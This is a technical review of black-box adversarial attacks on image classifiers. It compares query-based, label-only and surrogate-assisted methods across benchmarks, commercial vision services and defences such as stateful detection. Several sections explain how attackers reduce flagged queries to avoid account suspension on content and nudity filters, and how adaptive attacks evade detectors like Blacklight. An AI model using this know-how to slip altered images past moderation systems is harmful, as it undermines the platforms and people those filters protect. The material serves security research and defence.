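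Each ratio compares two different search methods, so it reflects both the value of scores and the quality of the search. SignHunter and RayS are more closely matched because both look for the best pattern of raised and lowered colour values by flipping whole groups of signs. SignHunter evaluates each flip using the target's scores, while RayS uses its labels. Both succeeded on every picture. In untargeted attacks, RayS averaged 512 queries and SignHunter 152, a ratio of 3.4. In targeted attacks, the ratio was 2.3.

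For attacks that estimate gradients, the gap depends more on the goal. NES, a score-based attack, estimates a gradient from the scores of randomly altered pictures, much as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack do from labels. The results below are for the $\ell_2$ norm.

| | NES (scores) | Sign-OPT (labels) | HopSkipJumpAttack (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, average queries | 685 | 1,367 | 2,692 |
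| Untargeted, success | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Targeted, average queries | 2,989 | 15,875 | 21,346 |
| Targeted, success | 90% | 75% | 74% |

On average, Sign-OPT needed twice as many queries as NES in untargeted attacks and more than five times as many in targeted attacks. It also failed on more images in the targeted attacks, so the real gap is wider than the averages show.

In theory, replacing exact slopes with signs multiplies the number of directions by only about 1.6, and the extra binary searches can raise the total ratio to about 5 when an attack tests few directions per step. The gaps between the best attacks on small pictures lie within that range, so the curvature of the boundary isn't needed to explain them. Curvature may explain the larger gap in targeted $\ell_2$ attacks, where the label-only attacker has to follow a curved boundary from a distant starting picture. Sign-OPT's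 results fit that explanation, though poorly chosen settings could produce the same pattern.

The gap may differ for larger images and other architectures. On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues found that most attacks needed more queries, or succeeded less often, against ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute this to the newer networks' simpler, less fragmented decision boundaries, which leave fewer wrong classes close to a typical photo.

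### Why the ratios are only rough

Score-based and label-only attacks usually start on opposite sides of the decision boundary. On an easy image, a score-based attack can finish after a few queries, while a label-only attack still has to move from its starting point toward the original image. The median for Sign Flip, a label-only attack, was exactly 120 queries on all four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which suggests a fixed overhead, perhaps from finding a starting point or checking progress only at intervals. The median for PPBA, a score-based attack, was 16 on ResNet-50. Much of the difference may therefore be overhead that has little to do with how informative a label is.

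The rule for success may also differ between label-only attacks and the others. Zheng and colleagues limit the size of the change to 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$ and 3 in $\ell_2$ for all attacks in the main ImageNet tests. Elsewhere they write that such a limit no longer applies to label-only attacks, because these begin with a large change and shrink it. If some label-only runs were counted as successes with changes above the limit, the table understates the gap.

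The results on hardened networks make this a serious possibility. In targeted $\ell_2$ attacks on a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, CISA succeeded on 86 per cent of pictures and Triangle Attack on 85 per cent, while no score-based attack exceeded 8 per cent. Scores cannot hurt an attacker, who can ignore them and run Triangle Attack. Either the two groups of attacks were run under different rules, or the score-based attacks in the benchmark were very badly suited to this target.

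In a chart of hard ImageNet photos, Zheng and colleagues also counted queries differently for the two kinds of attack. They left out photos for which a label-only attack found no starting point, but recorded photos that failed the corresponding step of a score-based attack as taking zero queries. The network had presumably already misclassified these zero-query photos. ResNet-50 gets about 24 per cent of ImageNet photos wrong, so if the published averages followed the same practice, they would understate the queries that score-based attacks need by about a quarter. On CIFAR-10, where ResNet-50 gets only about 6 per cent wrong, the effect would be small.

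The leaderboard also seems to contain copying errors. GeoDA has the same average, median and success rate on ResNet-50 under both norms. The targeted $\ell_2$ entry for the Evolutionary Attack matches Sign-OPT's $\ell_\infty$ entry in all three numbers. One average is 126,788 queries, although the budget is 100,000. None of these entries appears in the tables above, but they are a reason not to give much weight to a difference of 10 or 20 per cent.

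Even without such errors, comparing published attacks does not isolate how much the feedback helps. Suya and colleagues, who sorted black-box attacks by the attacker's access, showed this by adapting Square Attack, which changes random square patches, to a target that returns only its k highest scores. The adapted attack beat NES, the previous best in this top-k setting, but did worse than attacks that use only the label. A top-k attacker has strictly more information than a label-only attacker, so the shortfall reflects how little work has gone into top-k attacks.

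Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that rankings of models at a single distortion limit are unstable, because one network may hold up better against small changes and another against large ones. Rankings of attacks can also change with the limit. Zheng and colleagues varied the $\ell_\infty$ limit for score-based attacks on ImageNet. At 1/255, MCG, which uses surrogates, and Square Attack, which does not, each succeeded on 31 per cent of photos. At 32/255, every attack except NES succeeded on all of them. Zheng and colleagues write that surrogate-assisted attacks do better at any limit, but in their results MCG had no lead over Square Attack in success rate at either extreme.

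### What scores do in a combined attack

Score-based combined attacks use the target's scores to correct the surrogate, which labels cannot do directly. P-RGF, the attack by Cheng, Dong and colleagues that measures its own prior weight, is the simplest case. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, explains that P-RGF builds on the usual finite-difference estimate, which multiplies each random direction by the slope of the target's score along it. P-RGF tilts these directions towards the surrogate's gradient. Suppose a tiny change along one of them lowers the tiger-cat score from 0.6200 to 0.6197. Dividing the difference of −0.0003 by the length of the change gives the slope, which shows both which way to move and how much that direction matters. With labels alone, the difference would be zero, because the label would not change. Prior-OPT can recover slopes from labels,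 but only because it works at the boundary and runs a binary search for each slope.

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) describes GFCS, an attack that uses the target's scores to check whether a surrogate's gradients are helping. It steps along a surrogate's gradient and keeps the step if the target's margin falls. When the surrogate gradients stop helping, GFCS tries random combinations of the surrogate's class gradients, as output-diversified sampling does. With the cat photo, a fall in the margin from 0.41 to 0.40 is enough to accept a step. With only labels, the attacker would not know whether the surrogate was helping until the label flipped.

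BASES, the attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, adjusts the weights of its surrogates and uses the target's scores to compare the complete images that result. If three sets of weights give margins of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.25, the attack can continue from the second, which has the smallest margin. A label-only target would return "tiger cat" for all three, giving the attacker no reason to prefer any of them.

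MCG starts with a generator, a network that produces an adversarial change for a given photo, and adapts it to the photo under attack. It also fine-tunes a surrogate on the target's earlier answers so that the surrogate imitates the target more closely. If the generated picture fails, MCG switches to an ordinary query-based attack such as Square Attack. Labels can also be used for fine-tuning, but they give only the target's top class, without the ranking of the other classes that scores provide. Square Attack also needs the margin to choose between two changes that leave the label unchanged.

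An attack can also take its directions entirely from surrogates. PRISM, from *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), starts from a picture of the target class, as label-only attacks do, and moves it towards the original. An earlier attack estimated the gradient through queries, but PRISM takes it from a group of surrogates and avoids queries as far as possible until the picture is within the permitted distance. An attack that relies less on the target model for direction loses less when that model returns only labels.

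### Where surrogates lead in BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues rank MCG first among score-based attacks and CISA, which uses label queries to refine a transferred image, first among label-only attacks. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the target, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries for both targeted and untargeted attacks under both norms. Its distortion fell fastest during the early queries, as expected of an attack that starts from a transferred image.

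The CIFAR-10 results are less one-sided. Compared with the best label-only attack without a surrogate, CISA used 47 per cent fewer queries in untargeted $\ell_2$ attacks, but only 6 and 9 per cent fewer in the two targeted tests. In untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks it needed five times as many queries as Sign Flip. A smaller benefit on such small images agrees with the theory of surrogate priors. Prior-OPT's targeted results were also weak, but the two attacks differ enough that the causes may not be the same.

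In untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks, MCG averaged 38 queries per picture, but its median was 1, so at least half the attacks succeeded on the first query, before any feedback. If exactly half did, the rest averaged about 75 queries. P-RGF also had a median of 1 but averaged 244 queries, so under the same assumption the rest of its attacks averaged about 490.

For those harder pictures, a surrogate may help little. PPBA and Square Attack, which use no surrogate, averaged 65 and 79 queries in the same test, while four combined attacks (CG-Attack, P-RGF, BASES and Subspace Attack) averaged between 178 and 514. A surrogate is clearly the better choice for fooling the target on the first try, but PPBA had a lower average over many pictures than most of the combined attacks. On VGG-19, its average was lower even than MCG's, at 43 queries against 58.

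The benchmark cannot show whether a better combination exists, because Zheng and colleagues did not test query-based attacks in combination with one another. They explained that research on these attacks concentrates on search strategy under limited feedback. They tested 98 pairs of transfer-based attacks, and the best pair averaged a success rate of 78.5 per cent. It combined SIA, which applies different transformations to different parts of the picture, with an ensemble that averages the outputs of several surrogates.

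Suya and colleagues retested an earlier result in which ODS-RGF, a score-based attack with surrogates, had appeared stronger than Square Attack, which had none. When they gave Square Attack a starting picture from surrogates as well, the result reversed, with Square Attack succeeding on every photo and ODS-RGF on 97.7 per cent. The original claim had compared two attacks with different resources. Comparisons of Prior-OPT with Sign-OPT could mislead in the same way if readers take them as evidence for one particular way of using a surrogate.

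Suya and colleagues also recommend that benchmarks account for the attacker's running time. Some surrogate-based attacks succeed much more often if they run longer on the attacker's machine before sending any queries. Query counts leave out this extra computation, so comparing attacks by query count alone favours combined attacks over those that compute little locally.

### TransferBench: queries as a success check

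In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) examine whether the target's answers help an attacker beyond showing that an attack has succeeded. They study attacks that use a group of surrogates and refine the result with a few queries to the target. They evaluate these attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the project's site lists 15 attacks and 11 target models.

Each attack has two parts. The first uses weighted surrogates to make an adversarial picture, and the second queries the target and adjusts the weights. The simplest baseline weights all the surrogates equally and queries the target only to check whether the current picture fools it. With VGG-19 as the target and three surrogates, the attacker would alter the cat photo to fool the average of the three, submitting successive versions until VGG-19 mislabels one.

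According to the poster by Brau and colleagues, no method that adjusted its weights did better than this baseline. The abstract is slightly more cautious, reporting "little to no benefit" from refinement. The success check probably works well because a surrogate attack produces a series of different pictures. The tenth may fool the target when the fiftieth does not, so an attacker who checks along the way can stop at one that works. Each check also gives the attacker another chance to succeed, whether or not the attack uses any information from failed ones.

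The choice of surrogates mattered far more. Attacks transferred well when the surrogates and the target were of similar types, and success fell sharply when they came from different families. Brau and colleagues conclude that similarity between models, rather than the design of the algorithm, accounts for most of the gains reported in earlier papers. Those papers did not give their attacks equal resources. Brau and colleagues list three surrogates for Subspace Attack, four for GFCS and twenty for BASES.

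GFCS's headline result is a median of 6 queries and a success rate of 99.9 per cent, which Lord and colleagues reported for untargeted attacks on VGG-16 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. This pairing is favourable because both networks are convolutional and classify ImageNet photos. GFCS also sends a query after each small step, whereas a transfer attack could take the same steps on the surrogate and submit only the last picture. The median of 6 therefore does not show that the first five answers were useful.

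Most of the attacks in TransferBench need scores, and the eight published methods listed include none of the leading label-only combined attacks (CISA, SQBA and Prior-OPT). The benchmark therefore provides only indirect evidence about label-only attacks. However, its winning baseline needs only the label. If scores do not improve the choice of surrogate weights, an operator who hides them does not make this kind of attack harder.

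### What counts as a similar surrogate

If similarity between surrogate and target matters most, an attacker needs a way to recognise it. TransferBench groups networks by architecture, but architecture is not a dependable guide. Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between all pairs of 12 ImageNet networks: three ResNets, three ConvNeXts, three vision transformers and three Swin Transformers. Adversarial images always transferred noticeably between networks of the same family. Transfer between families followed no simple rule. For example, adversarial images transferred well between ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin, which is a transformer.

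Zheng and colleagues propose a different measure. They model the distribution of adversarial changes that work on each of two networks and calculate how much the distributions differ. Pairs with a smaller difference had higher transfer rates, which is not very surprising because the measure is close to measuring transfer itself. It is also hard to use against a hidden target, because the attacker would first need to query the target to collect adversarial changes that work on it. The measure is more practical for choosing surrogates that differ from one another, since the attacker already has all of them.

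Training can matter more than architecture when choosing a surrogate. In a further test, Zheng and colleagues used ordinary and hardened versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B as both surrogates and targets. With a standard transfer attack, the best surrogate for the hardened ResNet-50 was the hardened ConvNeXt-B, not the ordinary ResNet-50, and the best for the ordinary ConvNeXt-B was the ordinary Swin-B. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to differences in the spatial frequencies the networks use. The hardened networks concentrated on frequencies that their ordinary counterparts largely ignored, so a change designed for one kind of network mostly missed the frequencies that affect the other.

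A better attack algorithm hardly helps when the surrogate is poorly matched to the target. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes 28 transfer attacks that use an ordinary VGG-19 as the surrogate in untargeted tests. Their success rates ranged from 54 to 97 per cent against an ordinary ResNet-50, but only from 32 to 34 per cent against a hardened network. The attacks did not cause all of the hardened network's errors, since it misclassifies about 10 per cent of clean pictures.

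The methods at the top of the range on ResNet-50 are mostly those that modify the surrogate, so the wide range need not contradict the conclusion that algorithms matter little. LGV continues to train the surrogate and collects the versions produced along the way, while the Bayesian attack samples many variants of the surrogate's weights. A plain iterative attack on the unmodified VGG-19 succeeded on 67.5 per cent of pictures, LGV on 96.5 per cent and the Bayesian attack on 97.1 per cent. These gains come from a better set of surrogates, which is also where TransferBench found the largest differences. An attacker can evidently create some of that variety from a single downloaded network with extra training.

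### How far the benchmarks disagree

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues present combining surrogates with feedback from the target as the most promising route, while Brau and colleagues find in TransferBench that feedback adds almost nothing. They disagree mostly because they use different baselines. BlackboxBench compares combined attacks with attacks that have no surrogate, which measures the value of the surrogate and the feedback together. TransferBench gives every attack surrogates and varies how it uses the target's answers. The surrogate can therefore be very useful in the first comparison even if feedback adds nothing in the second.

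The numbers in BlackboxBench are compatible with both conclusions. MCG's median of one query means that transfer alone was enough for at least half the pictures. BASES and Subspace Attack, the two attacks in both benchmarks, did poorly in each. In BlackboxBench they used more queries on average than PPBA, which has no surrogate, and TransferBench found no advantage for them over a plain average of the surrogates. MCG and P-RGF, each the best combined attack in BlackboxBench for at least one norm, are not among the eight methods that Brau and colleagues list.

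There is still disagreement about why attacks succeed on pictures where transfer fails. P-RGF and MCG eventually succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture in the untargeted $\ell_\infty$ test, including those on which the first query failed. Either the target's answers helped, or the attacks simply made enough attempts. TransferBench suggests repeated attempts as an explanation when the query budget is small. That explanation is less convincing for a picture that takes hundreds of queries, and PPBA's near-perfect success without a surrogate shows that scores alone can guide a search. To settle the question, an experiment would use only pictures on which the equal-weight baseline fails, and compare refining the surrogate weights with an ordinary score-based search from the same starting picture.

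Results for label-only attacks depend on the goal as much as on the baseline. TransferBench stops an attack at its first success within a fixed distortion limit, whereas experiments with Prior-OPT continue and measure how small the change can become. When Ma and colleagues started four label-only attacks from transferred pictures, the mean distortions were close together after 1,000 queries but well apart after 10,000. The early result resembles TransferBench's, because most of the progress had come from the surrogate. The later differences came from how each attack used the target's labels, and a benchmark that stops at the first success cannot measure them.

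An attacker with a loose distortion limit and surrogates similar to the target model may therefore need only a few label queries to check for success. With a strict limit or a poorly matched surrogate, the attacker still relies mainly on label-only search. Neither benchmark has tested how well Prior-OPT or PARS-OPT performs under those conditions.

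## Trials on deployed services and defended models

Researchers can query benchmark models for free and without limit, but providers of commercial classifiers charge fees, limit how fast customers can send queries, and may watch for attacks. Researchers have tried label-only and combined attacks on such services since 2017, mostly with small samples.

### Early trials on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

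Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. They cropped photos with a clearly visible logo or face, resized them to 100 by 100 pixels, and gave the attack only the top name that Clarifai returned. An attack counted as successful if Clarifai named a different brand or person, or returned no name.

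Brendel and colleagues showed five altered photos for each model and published no success rate or query count. For a few photos, such as one with a Shell logo, the changes were about as small as on ImageNet networks. Most photos had a mean squared change between 0.001 and 0.01 per colour value. Ma and colleagues later used 0.001 as their threshold for success, and many of these attacks would have failed by that standard. Brendel and colleagues nevertheless described most of the altered photos as close to indistinguishable from the originals.

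In 2022, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* reported a trial on Google Cloud Vision of BASES, an attack that reweights a group of surrogates. The trial used 20 surrogates and 100 ImageNet photos that the service labelled correctly, and allowed changes of up to 12 on the 0-to-255 colour scale. BASES changed the top label of 91 per cent of the photos, with an average of 2.9 queries. An earlier combined attack, TREMBA, had needed 8 queries in a similar test.

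The average of 2.9 queries probably leaves out the failures, because BASES normally stops after 50 queries, and nine failures at 50 queries each would alone bring the average over 100 photos to 4.5. After its first query, BASES uses two queries for each change of weights, so 2.9 queries allow only about one change, and most of the success must have come from transfer.

The test for success was also loose, since an attack only had to move a different label to the top of Google's ranked list. For the alley photo in Google's documentation, swapping "Street" and "Snapshot" would count as a success, although the service would still return "Street" as a label.

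### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Most recent trials test transfer rather than label-only search. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compares nine transfer attacks on the image-labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Before any attack, these services labelled 81, 47, 49 and 64 per cent of the photos correctly. An attack called GRA lowered their average accuracy from 60 to 23 per cent, but more than half of the resulting 77 per cent error rate was already present before the attack.

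The ranking of attacks also changed from one service to another. GRA, published in 2023, did better than the 2018 attack MI on three of the four services, but on Huawei's, MI lowered accuracy to 25 per cent and GRA only to 34 per cent.

Two other trials used Baidu's service. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that its transfer attack succeeded at least 5 per cent more often than its rivals, but the test used only 60 photos, so a lead of 5 percentage points amounts to three photos. The paper also included a stricter test in which the correct label had to disappear from the top five, so merely reordering those labels did not count as a success.

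*DP-TRAE* (2025) uses adversarial changes to protect private photos from automatic recognition, so the "attacker" may be the photo's owner. The method starts with an image altered using a surrogate and refines it with a limited number of queries. It misled Baidu's classifier, judged by its top three categories, on 92 per cent of 50 photos, many of them before it had used all its queries. The paper attributes this to the initial changes made with the surrogate. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 81 to 97 per cent.

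*GreedyPixel* (2025) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition that reduced the correct class's score, sometimes to zero, but relied on the scores these services return. DPAttack is the clearest recent label-only case. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tests it on commercial services, among other targets, and reports that it outperformed earlier label-only attacks, particularly with few queries.

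In all these trials, the researchers could not inspect the system they attacked. An attack may fail because the network is robust, because the service resizes or compresses the picture first, or because of an undisclosed defence. If it succeeds, the researchers cannot tell how closely the surrogates resembled the service's model, and in TransferBench that resemblance mattered more than the algorithm. The operator can also replace the model at any time, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the trial.

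Success against a general labelling service is also little evidence that an attack would work against a security system. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that earlier label-only trials targeted services with an open query interface and no apparent monitoring for inappropriate content.

### What a query budget costs

An attack's cost depends on the fee per query, and its duration depends on the rate at which the service accepts queries. The table uses an illustrative fee of $1 per 1,000 queries and a rate of 2,400 queries a day, which is the number of posts the social network X allows each account, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025). A paid vision service would probably allow far more.

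| Queries per photo | Fee for one photo | Fee for 1,000 photos | Time for one photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.10 | $100 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 | 10 hours |
| 10,000 | $10 | $10,000 | 4.2 days |

A fee this low would hardly deter someone who wants to alter a single photo. Prior-OPT needed 6,800 fewer queries than Sign-OPT against Inception-v4, which would save only $6.80 per photo but almost three days.

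Fees matter more to researchers, who need many photos. Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier commercial trials of the Boundary Attack and QEBA used only three to five samples because of the expense. At the assumed fee, the 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack needs to converge would cost $1,200 per photo.

### When some queries cost more than others

On a content filter, the attacker's main expense may be the queries that the filter labels as harmful. A social network accepts thousands of holiday photos without complaint, but it may suspend an account after a few nude ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

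$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of one that the filter flags. In 2023, Facebook's published rules restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. From such rules, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one.

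They counted flagged queries in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, treating each photo's original class as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median distortion of 10 in $\ell_2$ or 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$.

| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $\ell_2$ | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | $\ell_2$ | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
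| Sign-OPT | $\ell_2$ | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | $\ell_2$ | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | $\ell_\infty$ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | $\ell_\infty$ | 328 | 244 | 74% |

Theory predicts that about half of an efficient attack's queries will count as violations, because the attack makes its queries where both answers are about equally likely. If X suspended an account after ten violations, as Salmani and colleagues guess, an attacker would lose an account about every 20 queries. An attack of 1,000 queries would then use up about 50 accounts, and one of 10,000 queries about 500.

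An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more harmless ones. Debenedetti and colleagues did this by replacing binary searches with searches that approach the boundary from the harmless side. On ResNet-50, their version of RayS made 2.4 times fewer flagged queries than ordinary RayS and 3.4 times as many harmless ones. By these figures, their version is better for the attacker if a flagged query counts as more than about 1.4 harmless ones.

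The trade-off was much worse for $\ell_2$ attacks. A modified HopSkipJumpAttack reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.6 but made about 1,400 times as many harmless ones. It saved roughly 340 flagged queries but added more than a million harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as a harmless one. That ratio is within the estimated range of 1,000 to 10,000, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that $\ell_2$ attacks of this kind are practical against deployed systems.

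Salmani and colleagues object that such attacks ignore the number of harmless queries they use. At X's posting limit, one account would need about 400 days to make a million harmless posts. Their own method adjusts the balance between harmless queries and others to suit any relative weighting of the two, and they report improvements of up to 40 per cent in some settings.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial nudity detector with 200 photos, one of the largest label-only trials on a real service. The detector rated each photo from 1 to 5, and they treated ratings of 4 and 5 as flagged. To reach a median $\ell_\infty$ distortion of 32/255, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If each account allowed seven flagged queries, the modified version would need about 12 accounts instead of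 25. These account numbers are hypothetical, because the service charged the same for every query, flagged or not.

The changes were noticeable, and the detector was much harder to fool than the networks in the other tests. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that rounding was responsible. The service accepts only 8-bit images, so no colour value can change by less than 1/255 (about 0.004), whereas RayS normally measures distances to 0.001.

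Rounding should also make $\ell_2$ attacks harder. If rounding errors behave like independent noise, they typically move a picture by about 0.001 towards or away from a flat boundary. Ma and colleagues measure distances ten times more finely than that, so published query counts may understate the queries needed against services that accept only 8-bit pictures.

Even a greatly reduced number of flagged queries may be too many. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred are plenty to alert a defender, who can then limit the account's rate, block it or have a person review it. Surrogates are therefore more valuable than total query counts suggest, because work on a surrogate isn't flagged. A transferred picture that fails to fool the filter still counts as a violation, however.

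### Stateful detection

An operator can also look for the attack itself by using stateful detection, which means storing recent queries, or short fingerprints of them, and comparing each new query with those already stored. Label-only attacks such as Sign-OPT send hundreds of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers seldom do.

Early systems tracked each account separately, so an attacker with several accounts could avoid them. Blacklight, published in 2022, compares query fingerprints across all accounts. It can also flag harmless queries that are nearly identical, such as successive frames from a security camera.

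Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, address this with a second check. Their system first groups similar queries, using a similarity measure with secret random elements. Within each group, it then tracks the target's scores for the class that the target predicted for the first picture. An attack chooses each query based on earlier answers, so these scores tend to drift in a pattern, while the scores of camera frames should vary without one. To detect the pattern, the system applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time, to groups of at least 15 queries.

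To test it, Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera frames. They used three label-only attacks (the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJumpAttack and a variant of it) and two score-based ones, with 20 sequences of each. They had set the thresholds using only Square Attack, so the label-only results also show that the thresholds carry over to other attacks. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

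| | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, detected | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The tuned Blacklight looks worse at detection partly because Lee and colleagues tuned it to maximise overall accuracy. If most queries in the tuning data were harmless, as in the test, this favours avoiding false alarms over catching attacks. The comparison with Blacklight at its recommended settings is more convincing, and there the new system detected more attacks and raised far fewer false alarms.

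The practical meaning of a 6 per cent false-alarm rate is unclear because the paper defines the rate in two ways. If it is the share of harmless queries that the system flags, a service with a million harmless queries a day would have 60,000 false alarms a day. If it is the share of flagged queries that are harmless, the number of false alarms depends on how common attacks are. The test also contained unusually many near-duplicates, so the rate on ordinary traffic might be lower.

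On average, the stateful detection system identified an attack after 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. This is early enough to stop HopSkipJumpAttack, which needs hundreds or thousands of queries. But DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on more than half of the photos within 50 queries. Combined attacks that succeed after two or three queries would finish before the system had received the 15 queries its statistical test requires. Stateful detection therefore works best against long searches, which a well-matched surrogate can make unnecessary.

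Attackers who adapt to the defence have also weakened stateful detection. Lee and colleagues tested an existing adaptive method, OARS, on 20 ImageNet photos with up to 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight, OARS succeeded on 35 per cent of the photos when combined with HopSkipJumpAttack and on 55 per cent when combined with the Boundary Attack. It never succeeded against the similarity check in Lee and colleagues' own system. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that Blacklight detected none of DPAttack's queries.

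Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, conclude that defences that respond to suspicious queries are a necessary but insufficient addition to robust training. They developed attacks that learn to bypass Blacklight, as well as a defence that withstood OARS. Nobody appears to have tested these attacks on Lee and colleagues' system, so its perfect detection rate applies only to the attacks its designers tried.

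### Whether hiding scores is a defence

Hiding scores withholds information from the attacker but does not move the decision boundary. Brendel and colleagues showed why this matters by attacking networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes their gradients vanish. A simple gradient-based attack failed completely on these networks. The Boundary Attack still worked, and needed only about 8 per cent more distortion on handwritten digits and 50 per cent more on CIFAR-10.

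Hiding scores forces attackers without a surrogate to make more queries, 1.5 to 4 times as many for the best attacks in BlackboxBench's CIFAR-10 tests. This is a modest obstacle if the attacker pays only a small fee per query, but it matters more under a strict rate limit.

Score-based attacks may lose their advantage over decision-based ones on a content filter. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that score-based attacks usually start from the forbidden picture, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. In BlackboxBench's untargeted $\ell_2$ test, Sign-OPT needed about twice as many queries as the score-based attack NES. If the filter flags 53 per cent of Sign-OPT's queries, as on ResNet-50, the two attacks make nearly the same number of flagged queries. However, Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical filter would publish scores.

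Hiding scores offers even less protection against an attacker with good surrogates. The BASES paper also tested a version of its attack for label-only targets. This version prepared a series of pictures in advance, using VGG-19 as a stand-in so that it needed no scores from the real target, and then submitted them one by one until one worked. The targeted attacks succeeded on almost every photo for five of six networks. On the sixth, a large vision transformer, the success rate rose from 18 per cent with the first picture to 63 per cent by the end of the series.

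An operator who hides scores can still use them internally, so hiding them is compatible with the detector by Lee and colleagues, which analyses scores that the attacker never sees. However, hiding scores also deprives customers of information about how certain the service is.

### Training against transfer and queries

A defender can also try to make the network itself harder to attack. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) examined ordinary training settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network's weights. They tested two attacks, a transfer attack using ten surrogates and Square Attack using 500 queries, both with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The table shows results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the network's accuracy on the altered pictures.

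| Learning rate | Accuracy on clean pictures | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

A low learning rate protected the network against transfer attacks but made it easier to attack with queries. Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that a low rate produces a less smooth network, whose gradients agree less with those of typical surrogates. Its loss also curves more sharply around each picture, so a smaller change can be enough to fool it.

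The pattern was similar on ImageNet, but the trade-off was worse. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 11 to 20 per cent, but it reduced accuracy on clean images from 69 to 47 per cent and robust accuracy against query attacks from 34 to 12 per cent.

Zimmer and Karame then searched for settings that help against both attacks, adjusting the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size together. For a single network, the best combination reached 51 per cent against transfer and 30 per cent against queries. Their earlier settings had averaged 8 and 28 per cent, so the gain was almost entirely against transfer. Groups of networks did better. Three networks trained on separate, unevenly divided parts of the data reached 51 per cent against transfer and 47 per cent against queries, with 90 per cent accuracy on clean pictures.

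Adversarial training was far more effective, raising a single network to about 69 per cent against transfer attacks and 68 per cent against query attacks. It lowered clean accuracy by only one percentage point compared with the tuned network. But it takes up to 40 GPU-hours per model, so tuning is attractive mainly to defenders who lack that much computing power.

Square Attack uses scores, so these experiments do not directly measure resistance to label-only attacks. The smoothness explanation should apply to those attacks too, because any search is easier when a smaller change is enough. For a combined attack such as Prior-OPT, a low learning rate would probably make the prior less useful by reducing the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, but it would also bring the boundary closer to the photo. Zimmer and Karame tested transfer and queries only separately, so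 it is unclear which effect is larger.
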